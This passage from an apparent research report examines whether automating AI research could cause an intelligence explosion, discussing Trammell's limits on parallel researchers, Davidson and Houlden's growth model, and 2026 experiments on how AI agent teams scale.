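Trammell distinguishes three cases for an intelligence explosion, assuming that the older models would predict one. If P grows at least as fast as research input, their predictions hold. If P grows more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Finding ways to raise P is itself research and faces the same limits.

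Putting such a limit into Davidson and Houlden's equations gives a rough estimate of how fast P would have to grow. The next table uses their median values, applies the limit from the start and leaves out the final limits on how good software can get.

| Rise in P each time software doubles | Pace of progress after ten software doublings |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 times the starting pace |
| 1.87-fold | 1.15 times |
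| 1.78-fold | Unchanged, so growth stays exponential |
| 1.41-fold | Half |
| None | About a fifth |

The gap between full acceleration and none is small here because r is only slightly above 1. With r at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, a 1.2-fold rise in P per doubling would be enough to keep the pace from falling. Their thresholds differ from Trammell's because they measure software by the number of extra researchers it is worth.

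A different kind of limit applies before research is fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, of which people still do some. With unlimited computing, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts research capacity at

L / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human labour, s is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With σ = 0.5, capacity can't exceed 100 times the human labour when AI does 90% of the tasks, or 10,000 times when it does 99%. This limit disappears once AI does everything, whereas Trammell's remains.

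### How AI researchers might get around the limits

AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and can share code and experiment logs, without years of training. He expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. That number would still be limited, because a million copies would write far more notes than any one of them could read.

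Copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied, for example by fine-tuning copies differently, but says current copies differ from each other much less than the members of a human team of the same size.

Better judgement, which the AI Futures Project, publisher of *AI 2027*, calls research taste, could reduce the number of experiments a project needs. If a good researcher can predict the results of half the experiments in a chain, the group can skip them, which shortens the chain and reduces the total work. Adding researchers only reduces each one's share of the work. Trammell accepts better judgement as a separate way for AI to speed up research, and his limit applies only to the benefit of adding researchers.

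According to Davidson and Houlden, the AI Futures Project estimated that an AI system as good as the best people at coding would speed up software progress by a factor of 5, and one as good as the best people at all AI research would speed it up by a factor of 417. The project added up specific gains, such as smaller and better-chosen experiments and less wasted computing, and allowed for a shortage of computing. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from judgement, though nobody has tested either figure on a system that can do all of this research.

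In the scenario's median forecast, going from the superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher takes eight months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that. Retraining each generation of models could slow the process, but including retraining hardly changed Davidson and Houlden's results.

Faster processors reduce the time a sequence of experiments takes. Suppose a project needs 100 training runs in a row, each lasting five minutes, and an AI researcher spends ten minutes thinking between runs. The project takes 25 hours. If the researcher thinks 30 times as fast, it takes just under nine hours, almost all of it spent on training. Adding a million researchers who can't predict the results would not shorten it further. Getting much below eight hours would require chips that finish each run sooner or a researcher who needs fewer runs.

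### Experiments with up to 100 agents

Researchers have started to measure how results change with the number of AI agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, and finding ways to attack a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could have a program score its attempts at any time. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model.

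Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using up to 100 agents. The agents worked alone, formed one large team with a shared forum for notes, or formed several teams of ten, each with its own forum. When they worked alone or in several teams, only the best result counted.

Agents working alone soon stopped adding much. Fifty agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. A simple model explains why. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N scores is about

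μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

for large N. On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into classes, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. The exact version of the formula then gives a best score of 70 with ten agents, 82 with 100 and 90 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds less because the agents don't build on each other's work. They only give the group more chances that somebody gets lucky.

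Teams that shared notes did better than luck alone would explain. On the same task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Teams did better on eight of the 12 tasks, and the next table shows how much their advantage varied.

| Task | Average score, one agent | Average score, team of ten | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
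| Formalising a proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 188% higher |
| Classifying nodes | 52.1 | 79.0 | 17% higher |
| Attacking a browser | 3.75 | 5.40 | 17% higher |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | 1% higher |
| Speeding up a language model's output | 0.72 | 1.33 | 8% lower |

Teams helped most on tasks that a single agent rarely completed. In tests with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams again added little on tasks that one agent could already do well.

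Larger teams sometimes did worse. Wang and colleagues tried a single large team on four tasks, and on each one the team's score fell when it grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Earlier research had found that large groups tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring.

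This is the clearest sign so far of the limit that Trammell describes. Splitting the 100 agents into ten teams avoided the decline, but it did not let all 100 cooperate on one line of work. Each team made its own attempt, so the gains from adding teams should also shrink as their number grows.

The experiment also shows that giving an agent more time can help very little. In the node-classifying task, lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, the same number of agent-hours as one working for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points. The speedup appears to be more than twofold mainly because the lone agents had almost stopped improving.

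### Shared ideas and duplicated work

Several smaller studies compared ways of organising four agents. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports how fast the agents' programs for graphics chips ran when the agents worked independently, shared their experience, or shared it and had specialised roles. The table gives the change in running time compared with independent work, so negative numbers mean faster programs.

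| Program | GPT-6 Astra, sharing | GPT-6 Astra, sharing and roles | GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing | GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% | −10% | +31% | −12% |
| 2 | −13% | −26% | +13% | −25% |
| 3 | −16% | −27% | No working program | No working program |
| 4 | −1% | −2% | −11% | −20% |

Sharing alone made Luna's programs slower in two of three cases, but sharing with roles produced the fastest program every time. Roles may help by stopping agents from all copying the same early idea, but this is a guess because the study did not measure how varied the agents' ideas were.

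Organising a team can also make it perform worse. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams of ten agents did worse when one agent assigned the work than when they only shared a forum. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the study that gave agents different specialities, because the two studies organised their teams differently and used different models and tasks.

*Athanor* (2026) describes four copies of an AI agent working on post-training, the stage that follows a language model's basic training. Within an hour, all four were using the same public collection of reasoning examples. Other collections they tried later scored lower, so this early agreement may have been sensible. The agents shared ideas and partly trained models within hours, and every new best model after the 21st hour combined training by several agents. These later models therefore depended on a sequence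 of earlier contributions, but this doesn't show how long one agent would have taken to produce the same sequence.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), the progress of parallel agents leveled off even when they could communicate. Four parallel agents beat one agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but on that task their average best score rose only 1.2% in the second half of the budget. Agents that could communicate did 13% better than separate ones on one task and slightly worse on another. In one test, 30 more proposals from each agent brought a gain of only 1.4%.

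The study found that teams did better if their agents periodically discarded their accumulated sessions and started afresh. On the one task where separate agents kept improving, a team that did this still finished 15% ahead of them. This suggests that the slowdown came partly from agents getting stuck on old ideas and partly from the task getting harder. Attributing all of it to the task would underestimate what parallel researchers can do.

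### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The fourth task in the forgetting study was to improve the training of a small language model called nanochat, and four parallel agents did no better than one. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports more success with nanochat. Its agents formed three teams that ran experiments at the same time on the network's design, the training schedule and the optimiser. Seven improvements came from several areas, including how the weights are initialised and how low the learning rate falls at the end of training.

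The two results may differ because the three teams worked on different parts of the problem, whereas four separate agents could all try the same few changes. But *AutoScientists* compares its whole system with a simple loop run by one agent, so other differences between the system and the loop may also have contributed.

Parallel workers can interfere with each other when they change the same thing. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested coding agents on 30 pairs of tasks, some of which conflicted. When both agents worked freely, their changes often interfered. Requiring agents to declare their changes in advance more than doubled the share of pairs that passed, matching the results of doing the tasks one after another. However, the system achieved this by running almost all the pairs one after another, even those that didn't conflict. A more flexible version let more work run in parallel, but in over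 half of the runs it blocked changes the agents had not declared.

The agents could have worked simultaneously on tasks that didn't conflict, but the software couldn't reliably identify those tasks. Better predictions of which changes depend on each other are a good example of parallelization technology because they would let more agents work on one program.

Communication also takes up a growing share of the effort. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares ways to organise agents, counts the messages in a debate as rounds times agents. If each of n agents takes k steps per round for d rounds, the language model runs about d × n × k times, compared with k for a single agent. Ten agents taking 20 steps per round for three rounds need about 600 runs instead of 20, so the debate has to produce a much better answer to be worth the computation.

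Some agents can't manage parallel experiments even when the task allows them. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent a tool for starting several training runs at once. On one problem, the agent started three runs, received empty logs, and finished with a score of zero. Agents had similar failures on other tasks and spent their time fixing the parallel runs instead of testing more ideas. This weakness is probably temporary, since other systems now handle parallel runs well.

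AIRA2, a system developed at Meta, keeps a collection of candidate programs. Whenever a worker becomes free, the system chooses one or two good candidates for it to improve or combine, so no worker has to wait for the others to finish. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, report that eight workers, each with its own chip, ran about eight times as many experiments as one worker.

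Running eight times as many experiments does not necessarily produce eight times as much progress. In machine-learning competitions, AIRA2 with eight workers beat an average of 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Progress slowed partly because a high rank is hard to improve. Long experiments also limit how many times one result can build on another. AIRA2 allows a single run to last up to nine hours. In 72 hours, eight workers could complete 64 runs of that length, but at most eight could form a sequence in which each run builds on the last.

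Agents can also share physical experiments. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent has its own robot, tests its own idea and copies successful methods from the others. The study reports that adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a working method.

### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could find the number at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then see whether better coordination tools raise that number. As the research problem, he recommends improving the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Programmers already compete to train it to a set standard in the shortest time, and since June 2024 they have cut the record from 45 minutes to under three.

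Wang and colleagues come closest to this experiment. They kept the time fixed and varied both the number of agents, from one to 100, and how the agents worked together. But they reported scores, which can't be converted directly into λ. Raising a score from 80 to 90 may take far more research than raising it from 50 to 60, so smaller gains with more agents could come from the task getting harder as well as from duplicated work. Trammell stresses that an experiment has to separate these two effects.

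Researchers could do so by measuring time instead. They would let a small team work until it matched a large team's best result, then divide the small team's time by the large team's. If one agent took 30 hours to reach what 100 agents reached in one hour, the speedup would be 30, and λ would be about 0.74 over that range. This works only if a lone agent keeps improving for long enough, and the agents in the node-classifying task did not.

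Work on the NanoGPT record offers another way to account for difficulty. In July the evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% reduction in training time costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It proposes comparing this with what AI agents achieve for the same money, to find the budget above which people are better value. Experimenters could use such a scale to express a team's progress as the human effort it replaces. They would still have to measure how long the team took, because an inexpensive method can be slow.

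The history of the record may also show how much of the work had to happen in order. In the paper behind his report, Trammell suggests checking whether the improvements are separable. If a change saves the same share of the time with or without the other changes, people could have discovered it in parallel with them. If it works only after an earlier change, people probably had to discover the two in sequence.

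METR (2026) classified the record-setting changes in April by how much thought they took and where the ideas came from. Some were routine, such as installing a newer version of a software library, and anyone could have tried them at almost any time. Others were new inventions, such as the Muon optimiser, which DeepSeek later used in much larger training runs. The classification does not show whether one change needed another, since an original idea may work alone and a routine adjustment may depend on all the changes before it. Researchers would have to test this by retraining the model with different combinations of changes, which takes little compute when a run lasts three minutes.

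These experiments are very small compared with the forecasts. The largest team had 100 agents and did worse than a team of 64, while Davidson and Houlden's illustration starts with 30,000 AI researchers and ends with 30 million. Those researchers would be far more capable than the agents in these tests and might cooperate much better.
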